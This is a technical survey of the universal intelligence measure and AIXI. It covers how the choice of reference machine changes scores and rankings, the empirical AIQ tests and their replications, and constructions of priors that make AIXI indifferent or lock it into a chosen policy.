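Several definitions of intelligence include efficiency. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines it as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time. The computer scientist Pei Wang defines it as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter consider these limits superfluous or wrong as part of a definition. They argue that if limits are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition need not mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. And a smaller brain would not make a rat more intelligent than a human if the rat could learn and solve problems equally well.

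The first half of this reply is weaker than the second. In the formal model, the environment waits for each action, however long the agent takes. An agent that needs a century for each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a second, so Υ does not by itself account for real-world time limits. But Υ does measure how efficiently an agent uses data, since an agent that needs fewer observations to find a good policy starts collecting rewards sooner.

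One can also measure efficiency separately. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) starts from Υ but replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks, and accounts for the hardware and energy used to perform them. Legg and Hutter call intelligence per unit of computation a key goal of AI research. Calculating this ratio requires a measure of intelligence that does not already include resources, which is a good reason to keep them out of the definition.

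The AI researcher François Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) examines this definition. Chollet's formal version also uses program lengths on a fixed universal machine, so it still requires choosing a machine.

Another objection is that Υ measures only behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine could score highly, because they do not care how a machine works if it can solve a huge range of problems.

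Block's example applies to Υ. A table can list AIXI's action for every possible history of up to n steps. The table is finite because there are finitely many such histories, and it earns exactly what AIXI earns for the first n steps. Total reward in any environment is at most 1, so the weighted sum of AIXI's rewards after step n approaches zero as n grows. A long enough table therefore scores arbitrarily close to the maximum, although it neither learns nor plans. No general method can fill in the entries, so the example doesn't help anyone build an agent, but it shows that a high Υ implies nothing about how the agent works inside.

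The philosopher John Searle argued that a system could answer questions in Chinese perfectly without understanding a word. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding affects performance in some well-defined environment, Υ already measures it, and that if it affects performance in none, it is irrelevant to their aim of building powerful and flexible machines. They say the same of consciousness, creativity and emotions, without denying that these exist.

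### A definition that nobody can compute

No program can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can calculate K. Legg and Hutter defend using an incomputable definition by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people run a list of statistical tests. If passing those tests defined randomness, a perfectly regular sequence constructed to pass them all would count as random. Similarly, a program consisting only of routines for common IQ questions might get a respectable IQ score but be useless for anything else. Legg and Hutter conclude that researchers should define intelligence as cleanly as possible and then look for better tests.

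The comparison with randomness supports using an incomputable definition, but Υ depends on the reference machine and randomness does not. The definition of randomness ignores constant differences in program length, so changing the machine does not change which infinite sequences are random. In Υ, those differences change the weights and can reverse the order of two agents. Imperfect tests of Υ therefore have a fixed target only after somebody has chosen a machine.

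Legg and Hutter sketch a test in which each program serves as an environment and the tester records how the agent performs in it. The tester could generate programs at random or work through them from the shortest upwards. With a fixed order, the agent's memory has to be reset between environments so that it cannot learn the order. The test would also need a computable measure in place of K. One candidate is Levin complexity, which counts a program's running time as well as its length, so a short program that runs for a very long time no longer counts as simple.

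José Hernández-Orallo had already used Levin complexity in the C-test, a set of sequence puzzles whose difficulty comes from a formula. For example, "a, d, g, j" continues with "m" and has complexity 9, while "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" continues with "g" and has complexity 12. Human results on the test were intuitively reasonable. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that the person or program taking it only predicts and never acts on an environment. Researchers are still developing such tests, and *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) presents a C-test that uses language models as its reference.

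Υ has remained a theoretical standard. *From AGI to ASI* uses it to describe a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI, and states that this use is "not literal". This use doesn't require calculating a score, but a single continuum still depends on some set of weights.

### Does Occam's razor justify the weights?

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) challenge the weights directly in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They welcome judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but reject Occam's razor as a reason for favouring simple ones. They find the word "simplicity" too vague and know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments or hypotheses are more likely to be true. Simple and complex things exist side by side, they argue, since elementary particles make up galaxies and organic molecules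 make up mammals. They accept that machine learning has practical reasons to prefer simple models, but say these do not imply that the truth is simple.

Dominitz and Manski also place Υ within decision theory, which studies choices by someone who does not know the true state of the world. Υ uses the Bayesian criterion, which averages a choice's results over all possible states, weighted by subjective probabilities. Other criteria, such as maximin and minimax regret, need no probabilities. Maximin judges a choice by its worst result, and minimax regret judges it by the most it can fall short of the best choice for the true state. Dominitz and Manski consider none of the three more intelligent than the others. They think intelligence lies in drawing up a realistic list of possible states, without excluding possibilities unless there is good evidence against them and without ignoring credible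 information.

K has an exact definition once the reference machine is fixed, so the charge of vagueness does not apply to it. But which of two environments is simpler can depend on the machine, and Occam's razor does not determine which machine is right.

Justifying the weights is harder. One could defend them as a marking scheme. An exam can give half its marks for algebra without implying that half of life's problems are algebraic, and Υ could likewise favour simple environments without implying that they are more common. The weights would then need a justification other than frequency. Legg and Hutter argue that people generally consider Occam's razor rational and that IQ tests reward its use. This supports a preference for simplicity in the everyday sense, but it does not establish that each extra bit of program length should halve an environment's weight, or on which machine to count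 the bits.

If the weights add up to at most 1, no more than a million environments can have a weight of one in a million or more, so all but finitely many complex environments must have very small weights. But the same is true of any list of positive weights with a finite total, including one that gives half of the total to a single very complex environment.

Maximin and minimax regret, which don't use probabilities, cannot replace the weights as long as the class contains every computable environment. One environment always gives a reward of 0, so every agent's worst result is 0 and maximin ranks all agents equally. Minimax regret also ranks them equally. Some environments give a reward of 1 only if the agent's first n actions spell out an n-bit password. There are 2^n possible passwords, so for any agent there is one that it produces with a probability of at most 2^(−n). In that environment,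 the agent's expected reward is almost 1 below that of the best policy. This gap approaches 1 as n grows, so every agent has the same worst-case regret.

Dominitz and Manski could answer that a list of all computable environments is unrealistically long. A shorter list might well break the ties, but someone would have to decide what to leave out, and Dominitz and Manski concede that words such as "realistic" and "credible" are vague. Their proposal therefore replaces a choice of weights with a choice of environments. *From AGI to ASI* mentions a similar objection, that average performance over all computable worlds may not matter for systems meant to be useful in this one. It answers that restricting the class of environments would require strong additional assumptions.

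The success of Solomonoff prediction does not justify the razor either. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, argues that the mixture predicts well in the long run because it gives every candidate source some positive weight, and that it is unclear what the preference for simplicity adds. Later data can make up for poor initial weights in prediction, but not in Υ, where the weights enter the final sum exactly as chosen. The argument that nearly any positive weights are good enough for a predictor therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of weights for the score.

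Experiments might give better support. Sterkenburg discusses work by Mingard and colleagues, who randomly set the parameters of neural networks and examined which functions the networks computed. Functions that a standard compression algorithm can describe briefly came up far more often than others. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the networks learn well because real data have the same kind of simplicity. Sterkenburg finds this interesting but sees no reason to treat that algorithm as a stand-in for a universal measure of simplicity. The result concerns one measure and the data that suit it. Such evidence could help someone choose between measures of simplicity, which Occam's razor alone cannot do because every reference machine provides its own.

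## 2006–2014: The search for a neutral reference machine

In the 2007 paper, Legg and Hutter checked their score against a list of properties a good measure of intelligence should have. Under "objective", they wrote that the score does not depend on any subjective criteria. Under "unbiased", they argued that basing the score on computation removes much of the cultural bias of ordinary tests, but conceded that "the relative intelligence of agents can change if we change our reference machine". The score is therefore objective only if the machine can be chosen objectively.

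Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. They also thought that natural choices of machine would hardly affect the ranking of their table learners, but they offered no calculation for either claim.

### How three bits reverse a ranking

Suppose one environment gives a reward of 0.01 for going up in each of the first 100 cycles, and another gives the same reward for going down. On one reference machine, the "up" environment has complexity 2 and the "down" environment has complexity 5. On a second machine, these complexities are swapped. If only these two environments counted, three simple agents would score as follows.

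| Agent | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes up | 1/4 = 0.250 | 1/32 ≈ 0.031 |
| Always goes down | 1/32 ≈ 0.031 | 1/4 = 0.250 |
| Starts with up, switches if that earns nothing | 0.281 | 0.279 |

The two constant agents swap places, although each complexity changes by only 3 bits. The invariance theorem does not prevent this, because it limits the change in each weight separately. If complexities on the two machines differ by up to c bits, one weight can grow by a factor of 2^c while another shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio between two agents' scores can change by a factor of up to 2^(2c). Here c is 3 and the factor is 64, just enough to turn a ratio of 8 to 1 into 1 to 8.

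The theorem therefore guarantees a ranking only if one agent scores more than 2^(2c) times as much as the other. Unless the translators are very short, no two agents' scores differ that much. One environment gives a reward of 1 in the first cycle whatever the agent does. If its program takes 20 bits, every agent scores at least 2^(−20), and since no score exceeds 1, no agent can score more than 2^20 times as much as another. The theorem then guarantees no rankings once c reaches 10 bits, and translators between real programming languages are far longer than that.

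The third agent in the table gives some support to Legg and Hutter's expectation about capable agents. It loses only 0.01 by trying the wrong direction first, so it scores nearly the same on both machines and beats both constant agents on each. But this works only because a wrong first action loses so little reward. If the first action decided the whole reward, this agent would score the same as the one that always goes up, and changing the machine would affect it just as much.

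### A machine that favours chess

A reference machine built to distort the score can distort it much more. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) proved that for any environment, there is a reference machine on which that environment determines almost the whole score.

The construction modifies an ordinary universal machine. On the new machine, the one-bit program "1" runs the chosen environment μ. If a program begins with n+1 zeros, the machine runs the remaining bits as the ordinary machine would. A program that begins with fewer zeros, followed by a 1, never produces anything. The chosen environment has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have a weight of less than 2^(−n). For every agent π,

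V(π, μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ)/2 + 2^(−n)

If the chosen environment is chess and n is 10, an agent's score is half its value at chess plus less than 0.001. Deep Blue would then score close to the maximum, although Legg and Hutter placed it below their basic table learner.

Hibbard also showed that AIXI can lose its top rank if the score uses a different machine from the one that defines AIXI. One can list every action AIXI might take in its first n steps, then build an environment that gives AIXI no reward for any of them but rewards some other agent at every step. If most of the available reward falls within those steps and the new machine gives this environment a large weight, the other agent can outscore AIXI. Hibbard concluded that the measure needs a constraint on the reference machine to be unbiased.

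Hibbard proved that weighting all environments equally, to avoid favouring any of them, can make the score useless. The proof uses finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states and a table that gives the next state, the observation and the reward for each state and action. There are finitely many such machines of a given size, so they can all have equal weights. If no environment ever returns to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards.

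The score can distinguish between agents only if some environments count for more than others. If an environment gives a reward of 0 for some action in some state, changing only that reward to 1 produces another environment in the class. The agent behaves identically in both until it reaches that state, which happens at most once, so across the class it receives the two rewards equally often. The same is true for every state and action. If all environments count equally, past rewards therefore carry no information about future ones, and learning has no value.

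### Restricting the machines

Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine, for example by limiting the number of states and symbols it can have. A Turing machine's rule table has one entry for each combination of a state and a symbol, so such a limit leaves only finitely many machines. A low limit would exclude a machine with a million random bits built in, because a table that small could not hold them.

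But the limit gives no basis for choosing between the machines that remain. The two machines in the up-and-down example could have tables of the same size that differ only in which symbol means "up". Counting states and symbols also measures simplicity only within one formalism, and the same machines could rank differently in another.

Another restriction starts from a standard machine and allows only machines that have short translators to and from it. Both directions matter because Hibbard's rigged chess machine can run any ordinary program with n+1 extra bits, or 11 when n is 10, so a limit in that direction alone would allow it. The standard machine, however, needs a full chess program to imitate the rigged one, so a limit on translators in this second direction would exclude the rigged machine if chess takes a long program.

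This restriction works well against bias towards complex environments but less well against bias towards simple ones, because simple environments need only short translators. The up-and-down example needs a difference of only 3 bits. Someone must also choose the standard machine, so the original problem remains.

A test can instead restrict its questions. Hernández-Orallo's C-test consists of sequence puzzles whose intended rule is significantly simpler than any alternative. Legg and Hutter point out that this makes the test less sensitive to the reference machine. If the intended rule is 20 bits shorter than every rival, it stays the shortest on any machine that changes each complexity by less than 10 bits. This remedy does not work for Υ, because Υ sums over all computable environments, including those whose order of simplicity depends on the machine.

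### Müller's random walk between machines

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2006), Markus Müller tried to replace the single reference machine with a weighted average over all universal machines. The weights would depend on how easily the machines imitate one another, since an unnatural machine should be hard to imitate.

Müller gives the example of a machine with a million random bits built in. This rigged machine behaves exactly like an ordinary machine after receiving a single 1, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits of description before it can behave like the rigged one.

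Müller used this asymmetry to define a random walk. Once a machine has received some input, it behaves like another machine that receives only the remaining input. The walk starts at any universal machine, and each step feeds the current machine a random bit and moves to the machine that results. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that one. If the ordinary and rigged machines were the only two, the walk would leave the rigged machine immediately and almost never return.

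Müller hoped that the walk over all universal machines would settle into a stationary distribution, in which each machine has a fixed long-run share of the visits. Averaging over the machines, weighted by these shares, would give every string a probability, and so a complexity, that did not depend on choosing one machine.

No stationary distribution exists. Müller proved this by constructing an endless sequence of universal machines, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it becomes an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it becomes the next machine in the sequence. Every Mᵢ is universal, because i zeros lead to a machine that can imitate all others. But the chance of i zeros shrinks so quickly that a walk starting at M₁ may never leave the sequence. The probability of staying in it forever is

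1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.29

A walk that stays in the sequence never returns to M₁. Since all universal machines can imitate one another, this means the walk spends a vanishing share of its time at every machine, wherever it starts, so the weights Müller wanted would all be zero. He compares the sequence to a computer virus, because each machine mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

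Smaller sets of machines can have a stationary distribution. In one of Müller's examples, whenever a certain string of bits (the reset word) appears in the input, the machine starts to imitate one fixed universal machine, so the walk keeps returning to that machine. The resulting weights are well defined, but they depend on the reset word and the fixed machine chosen.

#### Renaming the outputs

Müller has a second argument, which applies beyond the random walk. For any machine, one can build another that runs the same programs but relabels their outputs by a reversible, computable rule. In physics, for example, a string describing the particles in a box of gas might list their positions first or their velocities first. The two encodings can give the same state of the gas different complexities, and nothing about the gas makes one of them correct. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove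 the dependence on the machine must fail because of this ambiguity.

The two machines in the up-and-down example could differ by such a relabelling, with "up" and "down" exchanged. A criterion that ignores names gives no basis for choosing between them. It could require a third machine that gives both environments the same weight, which is easy to arrange for a single pair. But the relabellings that Müller considers can turn one string into infinitely many others, which cannot all have the same positive probability.

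Müller's argument is strong against any purely mathematical criterion that treats relabelled machines alike, but it does not rule out choosing a machine for other reasons, such as how well it suits the world in which agents will act.

### Choosing a machine to suit the world

Hibbard proposed basing the measure on an ordinary programming language with numerical operations and setting lower and upper limits on the length of environment programs. People predict events by noticing that a situation resembles earlier ones, and numbers allow more kinds of resemblance than bare symbols do. The best human predictions of the physical world also use numerical programs. A language with built-in arithmetic would therefore give more weight to environments that resemble the physical world. The lower limit on length would keep a few very short programs from dominating the score.

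This gives a reason to prefer one machine to another, but it changes what the score measures. Hibbard accepts this change, writing that a useful measure depends on how its weights abstract from our world. Which of two environments counts as simpler could still depend on the choice of numerical language.

In *Intelligence as inference or forcing Occam on the world* (2014), Sunehag and Hutter accepted that the choice of machine is arbitrary and proposed learning one that suits the agent's environment. They treated Occam's razor as an instruction to look for a machine on which good programs are short, rather than as a claim that good programs are already short. A programmer who often writes card games does something similar by building a library with commands for shuffling and dealing, so that each new game takes only a few lines.

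This is a sensible way to build an agent, but it is harder to use for comparing agents. Agents in different environments would learn different machines, so scoring each agent with its own machine would put the scores on different scales. A tester could use one learned machine for every agent, but the scores would then favour agents suited to the environment where that machine was learned.

### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

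Some reference machines are bad choices, but the score might still give sensible results on an ordinary one. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), partly to check this.

Legg and Veness considered which environments different reference machines would favour. A machine like the programming language Lisp would favour environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one like Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. A more complex machine might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, which would bring the test closer to real life but take much more work to develop. For their first tests, they chose a very simple machine based on BF, a minimal programming language.

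BF has eight instructions, which move a pointer left or right along a tape of cells, raise or lower the number in the current cell, read input, write output, and start or end a loop. Legg and Veness added a ninth instruction that writes a random number, so that environments could involve chance. The program receives the agent's latest and earlier actions as input. The first number it outputs is the reward, which the test converts to a scale from −100 to +100, and the next is the observation. In the standard version, each cell holds one of five symbols, so the agent has five possible actions.

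#### Sampling environments

The test generates environment programs at random, bit by bit, until each program ends. Short programs therefore turn up more often, and the test doesn't have to calculate K. The AIQ is the agent's average reward over the sampled programs. Every program for an environment counts towards that environment's weight, whereas Υ counts only the shortest.

AIQ saves computation by running only the programs it samples, without computing the complexity of each environment. The C-test had to run more than 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of a 15-symbol program.

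Because some programs run forever, the test discards any that exceeds 1,000 computation steps in one cycle, as about 10% do. It also removes pointless code, such as an instruction to raise a number followed by one to lower it, and rejects programs that never read or never write. These practical rules also change which environments count, so the reference machine in AIQ is in effect BF together with the rules.

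Legg and Veness looked at some of the environments and found that programs of fewer than five symbols were not very interesting and that many programs of about 30 symbols already seemed incomprehensible. Nearly 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer. To make their estimates more precise, they drew more samples from the kinds of program on which the results varied most and corrected the average for the uneven sampling.

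#### Putting random behaviour at the midpoint

The first bit of each program determines whether the test reverses the sign of all its rewards. Every environment therefore has a mirror image with the same weight, in which a reward of 40 becomes −40. An agent that acts at random behaves the same way in both, so its expected rewards cancel and its AIQ is zero, the midpoint of the scale. If rewards ran from 0 to 1, the mirror image would replace each reward r with 1 − r, and the midpoint would be 1/2. Legg and Veness took the idea of this baseline from Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe.

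The cancellation applies to every agent that ignores its rewards. Agents that always go up or always go down would therefore both have an AIQ of zero on any machine with this sign bit, and the reversal in the up-and-down example could not occur. But the sign bit only balances each environment against the same environment with its rewards negated. One learner might be better when the same action keeps earning reward, and another when it has to alternate between actions. Their ranking still depends on how much weight the machine gives to each kind of environment.

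#### Agents and scores

Legg and Veness tested six agents:

- Random chooses every action at random.
- Freq records the average reward of each action and usually takes the best one, ignoring all observations.
- Q(0) is a standard learning method that estimates the long-run reward of each action after each observation.
- Q(λ) also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions.
- HLQ(λ) works like Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate.
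- MC-AIXI, the approximation of AIXI that learned to play Pacman, builds a model of the environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

Legg and Veness ran each agent on 10,000 sampled programs per test, except MC-AIXI, which needs far more computation. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the AIQ scores rose in the order of this list, from zero for Random to the highest for MC-AIXI, as they had expected. In shorter trials, all the learners scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its complex model takes longer to learn. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations for planning consistently raised its score.

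Legg and Veness checked the ranking only on BF, the first reference machine they tried, and found it somewhat encouraging that their first attempt had worked. They also varied BF itself, using 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5, more cells for observations, and the opposite order of reward and observation. They reported qualitatively similar results for all these variations and called for tests on other machines.

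They also argued that very powerful agents such as AIXI would score highly on any reference machine if they could train on sample environments before the test. An agent could learn during training which environments the machine weights most heavily, and its mistakes there would not count. The 2007 score, Υ, allows no training, so this argument does not apply to it.

#### Replications

In *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (2016), Ondřej Vadinský repeated the experiments with newly sampled programs. In the standard version with five symbols, the agents ranked in the same order as before. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the best scores of the four simpler learners were each about 1 point lower than in the original, and MC-AIXI's was 4.3 points lower. Legg and Veness had not published the exact settings they used for MC-AIXI, which may explain the larger difference.

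An agent's settings strongly affect its AIQ score. Vadinský tried 840 combinations for MC-AIXI, which scored 47.5 on average in the longest trials. One group of settings, under which the agent looked only one step ahead, averaged 26.8, while the best group averaged 51.9. An AIQ score therefore describes a particular configuration of an agent, and a fair comparison of two methods requires searching for good settings for each.

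Changing the number of symbols to 2, 10 or 20 changed the order of the agents, contrary to the original report. Every agent's score except Freq's fell as the number of actions grew, and MC-AIXI's fell most. Vadinský suggests that the agents' settings may have been too finely tuned to the five-symbol version. Changing the number of observation cells had little effect on any agent except MC-AIXI. In the full study, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), Vadinský judged the test reliable overall but dependent on the reference machine and sensitive to its settings.

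The change in the agents' ranking is only indirect evidence about reference machines. Going from 5 symbols to 20 changes how programs describe environments, but it also gives the agent 20 actions to try, which takes longer. An agent could fall in the ranking for either reason. A cleaner experiment would change only the programs' language and keep the actions, observations and trial lengths the same.

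Later work has continued to use BF. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) again used the five-symbol version, to compare Q-learning with VPG and PPO, two methods that train neural networks to choose actions. All three reached similar maximum scores given enough training, but their scores differed widely after short training.

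Legg and Veness had suggested a second test using an unrelated machine, the one from the C-test. Its programs use three single-symbol registers instead of a tape, and adding instructions for input and output would make them interactive. Testing the same agents with both machines would show whether their ranking stays the same when one simple language is replaced by another. Even if it did, the result would apply only to those agents and machines, since Hibbard's construction shows that some universal machines give a different ranking.

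## 2015: Reference machines that make AIXI fail

Hibbard's rigged machine distorts agents' scores but not their behavior. In 2015, Leike and Hutter rigged the machine that AIXI uses to form its expectations. A predictor with a bad machine makes only a limited number of extra errors, but they proved that no similar guarantee holds for AIXI. With one kind of machine, AIXI has no reason to prefer any action to any other. With another, it follows whatever computable policy the machine's designer picked, unless it expects almost no reward from that policy.

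### The mixing lemma

One way to rig a machine is to start from an ordinary universal mixture ξ and add weight to a single environment ρ:

ξ′ = q × ξ + q′ × ρ

Here q and q′ are fractions with q > 0, q′ ≥ 0 and q + q′ ≤ 1. By the mixing lemma, ξ′ is also a universal mixture.

To prove that ξ′ is a universal prior, we only need to show that its weights are positive and add up to at most 1. Each environment ν other than ρ has weight w(ν) in ξ and q × w(ν) in ξ′. Since ρ was already in the sum, its new weight is q × w(ρ) + q′. All the new weights are positive because q is positive, and they add up to at most q + q′, which is at most 1. Leike and Hutter also want a program to be able to approximate the weights from below, and multiplying by fractions preserves this.

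Suppose the shortest program for ρ has 100 bits, so that its weight in ξ is 2^(−100). With q = 0.01 and q′ = 0.99, the weight of ρ rises to just over 0.99, and ρ accounts for nearly all of what AIXI expects. Every other environment keeps a hundredth of its former weight, which is equivalent to making its program only about 6.6 bits longer.

### The indifference prior

The indifference prior applies to an agent that lives for a fixed number of steps, m. Suppose there are two actions, written 0 and 1. The rigged machine U′ treats the first m bits of each program as a key and runs the rest of the program on the ordinary machine U. It passes the agent's actions to the running program, flipping the action at each step where the key has a 1.

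All 2^m keys have the same weight. Whatever the agent does, each possible sequence of m actions reaches U under exactly one key. The probability of any percepts on U′ is therefore the average of their probabilities over all action sequences, which does not depend on what the agent did.

In the example with the white and black buttons, m = 2, white is 0, black is 1, and the weights are again 0.4 for environment A and 0.6 for B. Key 00 changes nothing, so its column gives the values on the ordinary machine.

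| Agent presses | Key 00 | Key 01 | Key 10 | Key 11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, white | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| White, black | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Black, white | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Black, black | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Each row contains the same four numbers in a different order. On U′, AIXI's plan of pressing black and then adapting to the result is also worth 0.92, compared with 1.04 on the ordinary machine. The first result may reveal something about the first bit of the key, but the result of the second press depends on the second bit, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

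Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. If it breaks them by taking the first action on its list, it always presses white. With more than two actions, one can arrange them in a circle and use each symbol of the key as the number of places to move round it.

The machine U′ is universal because a key of m zeros leaves every action unchanged, so any program for U runs on U′ with m extra bits. The construction needs a finite lifetime because the key must be finite. An infinite key would scramble every action, but no finite program could turn the scrambling off, so U′ would not be universal. An agent that lives longer than m steps is still indifferent about its first m actions, but its later actions reach U unchanged, so it can again prefer one to another.

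Leike and Hutter compare this with prediction, where a bad machine can likewise spoil a long but limited period.

### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior can make an agent perform badly for its whole lifetime, however long. Its designer chooses a computable policy π and defines an environment ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as the ordinary mixture ξ. Once the agent departs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The environment ν belongs to the class of environments because ξ does and a program can compute π's actions and compare them with the agent's.

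Leike and Hutter blend the two, using a small number ε:

ξ′ = 1/2 × ν + ε/2 × ξ

By the mixing lemma, ξ′ is a universal mixture. The weights 1/2 and ε/2 add up to less than 1, but only their ratio affects AIXI's choices.

Now suppose that AIXI has followed π so far and has seen some history h. Both parts of the blend gave this history the same probability, ξ(h). The share of the weight that belongs to ν is then

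(1/2 × ξ(h)) / (1/2 × ξ(h) + ε/2 × ξ(h)) = 1/(1+ε)

and the remaining share, ε/(1+ε), belongs to ξ. The history cancels out, so the shares are the same after a million steps as they were at the start. AIXI still learns what to expect while it follows π, because the weights inside ξ change in the usual way. But it never learns whether a departure would really be punished.

For ε = 0.01, the shares are about 0.990 and 0.0099. AIXI compares its options as follows:

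- If AIXI keeps to π, both parts of the blend predict the same rewards, so the expected reward is what ξ alone predicts for π.
- If AIXI departs, ν pays nothing and ξ pays at most 1, so the expected reward is at most 0.0099.

AIXI therefore keeps following π whenever ξ gives π an expected reward above 0.01. If π is "always press white" in the button example, pressing white twice is still worth 1.00, but the value of starting with black falls from 1.04 to about 0.01.

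The condition that π's expected reward exceed ε is necessary because the threat of losing future reward deters AIXI only if it has enough reward to lose. If π has led AIXI into a situation where it expects only 0.001, a 1% chance that departing is safe may be worth taking. If departing is in fact safe, the first positive reward afterwards refutes ν, because ν gave such a reward a probability of zero. One experiment would then remove the threat permanently, but when the condition holds, the experiment's expected reward is too low for AIXI to try it.

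With a smaller ε, AIXI keeps following π even when π's expected future reward is lower. Leike and Hutter use this to make AIXI imitate π as closely as they like. If the discount is 0.99 per step, rewards after step 459 make up less than 1% of the total, so AIXI only has to copy π until then. There are finitely many histories of that length, and π has a positive expected reward after each of them, because some environment that fits the history still gives some reward. If ε is below the smallest of these expected rewards, AIXI copies π for all 459 steps. Its value then differs from π's by less than 0.01 in every environment, including uncomputable ones.

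If the agent has a finite lifetime, π no longer has to be computable, because a finite table can list everything a policy does in that time. For any deterministic policy, there is then a reference machine on which it is the only optimal policy.

Leike later reworked the proof to also cover smaller classes of environments, which often do not contain their own mixture. Each environment gets a modified copy that behaves identically while the agent follows π but gives zero reward once the agent deviates. The copies have a total weight of 1 − ε and the originals have a total weight of ε. As before, observations made while following π cannot shift weight between the two groups.

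#### A simulated agent in a corner

*AIXIjs* (2017), which describes small simulations of AIXI and related agents, includes a version of the dogmatic prior. An agent starts in the corner of a grid, where it loses 1 point per step, and could walk to a dispenser that often gives 100 points. Its prior assigns a high probability, though less than 1, to the neighbouring squares being traps, where it would lose 5 points per step forever. The grid contains no traps, but the agent stays in the corner for the entire run and never earns a positive reward.

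The simulation confirms that a planning agent will not test such a belief. It does not show which reference machines would lead to one, because the programmer wrote this prior by hand for a small set of possible grids.

### Prediction, bandits and decision processes

AIXI does not succeed in every computable environment, and with the dogmatic prior it does not succeed even in several of the simpler kinds of environment that researchers usually study.

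In a prediction task, the agent guesses the next bit of a sequence and earns 1 for each correct guess. Leike and Hutter consider a policy π that gets every third bit right. If the sequence is all zeros, for example, π could guess 1, 1, 0 and repeat. This earns an average of 1/3, which is less than the 1/2 expected from random guessing but well above 0.01, so a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow π forever.

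AIXI learns the sequence here because, as *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* observes, an agent that knows its guess and its reward can work out what the correct bit was. After enough zeros, AIXI expects the next bit to be 0. It still guesses 1 when π does, because it assigns a probability of about 99% to losing all future reward if it guesses 0.

The dogmatic machine for ε = 0.01 can run any ordinary program if 7 bits are added to it. For a Solomonoff predictor, this raises the bound on errors over the whole sequence by at most 7, but AIXI with the same machine can keep making two errors in every three guesses forever.

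A **bandit** is a row of slot machines, each of which pays out with its own fixed but unknown probability. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any machine that pays something. If one machine pays 1 with probability 0.1 and another pays 1 with probability 0.9, AIXI can stay at the first and earn 0.8 less per step on average than it would at the second. Trying the second machine a few times would lose almost no reward, because no choice in a bandit does lasting damage. But the dogmatic prior gives most of its weight to an environment in AIXI's mixture that is not a bandit.

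In a Markov decision process, AIXI can get stuck in any loop that yields positive reward. For example, a cleaning robot might go back and forth between two rooms for a reward of 0.05 per step and never enter a third room where the reward is 1.

Leike and Hutter state that any Bayesian agent whose environments react to its actions is susceptible to these failures if someone can set the prior weights freely, so the failures do not come from the enormous size of AIXI's class of environments. They name one notable exception, in which the environments are limited and the agent must look further and further ahead.

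### When the threat fails

AIXI succeeds at prediction if it considers only its next reward. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* analyses this case for computable bit sequences, where the number of errors has a finite bound, and leaves longer horizons as "a challenge for the future". Because of the dogmatic prior, no such bound can hold for all longer horizons on every machine.

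Whether the threat works depends on how many future rewards AIXI counts. Suppose π repeats the guesses 1, 1, 0 on a sequence of zeros, AIXI has learned the sequence, and π is about to guess 1. If AIXI counts only the next reward, following π is worth almost nothing, which is below ε. Guessing 0 is worth nearly 0.0099, so AIXI guesses 0, earns a reward and is free of the threat. An agent that counts the next two rewards also escapes, when it reaches the first of π's two wrong guesses. An agent that counts three never departs from π, because the next three guesses always include a correct one, so following π is worth 1/3 on average.

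The exception for decision processes comes from Hutter's self-optimizing theorem. It guarantees eventual success for any positive weights if the mixture contains only ergodic Markov decision processes, in which no mistake is permanent. The environment ν is not in this class because its punishment is permanent. The mixing lemma only allows mixing in environments from the class, so the construction of this dogmatic prior fails there.

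An ergodic environment can still punish a departure for a very long time, say a million steps. The theorem therefore also requires the agent to look further ahead as it gets older. An agent with a fixed discount of 0.99 gives half of all weight to its next 69 rewards at any age, so it gives almost no weight to rewards that come after a million steps of punishment. Hutter mentions the discount 1/k² as one that satisfies the theorem. It makes an agent look ahead in proportion to its age, so any fixed period of punishment eventually becomes a small part of the future that the agent considers.

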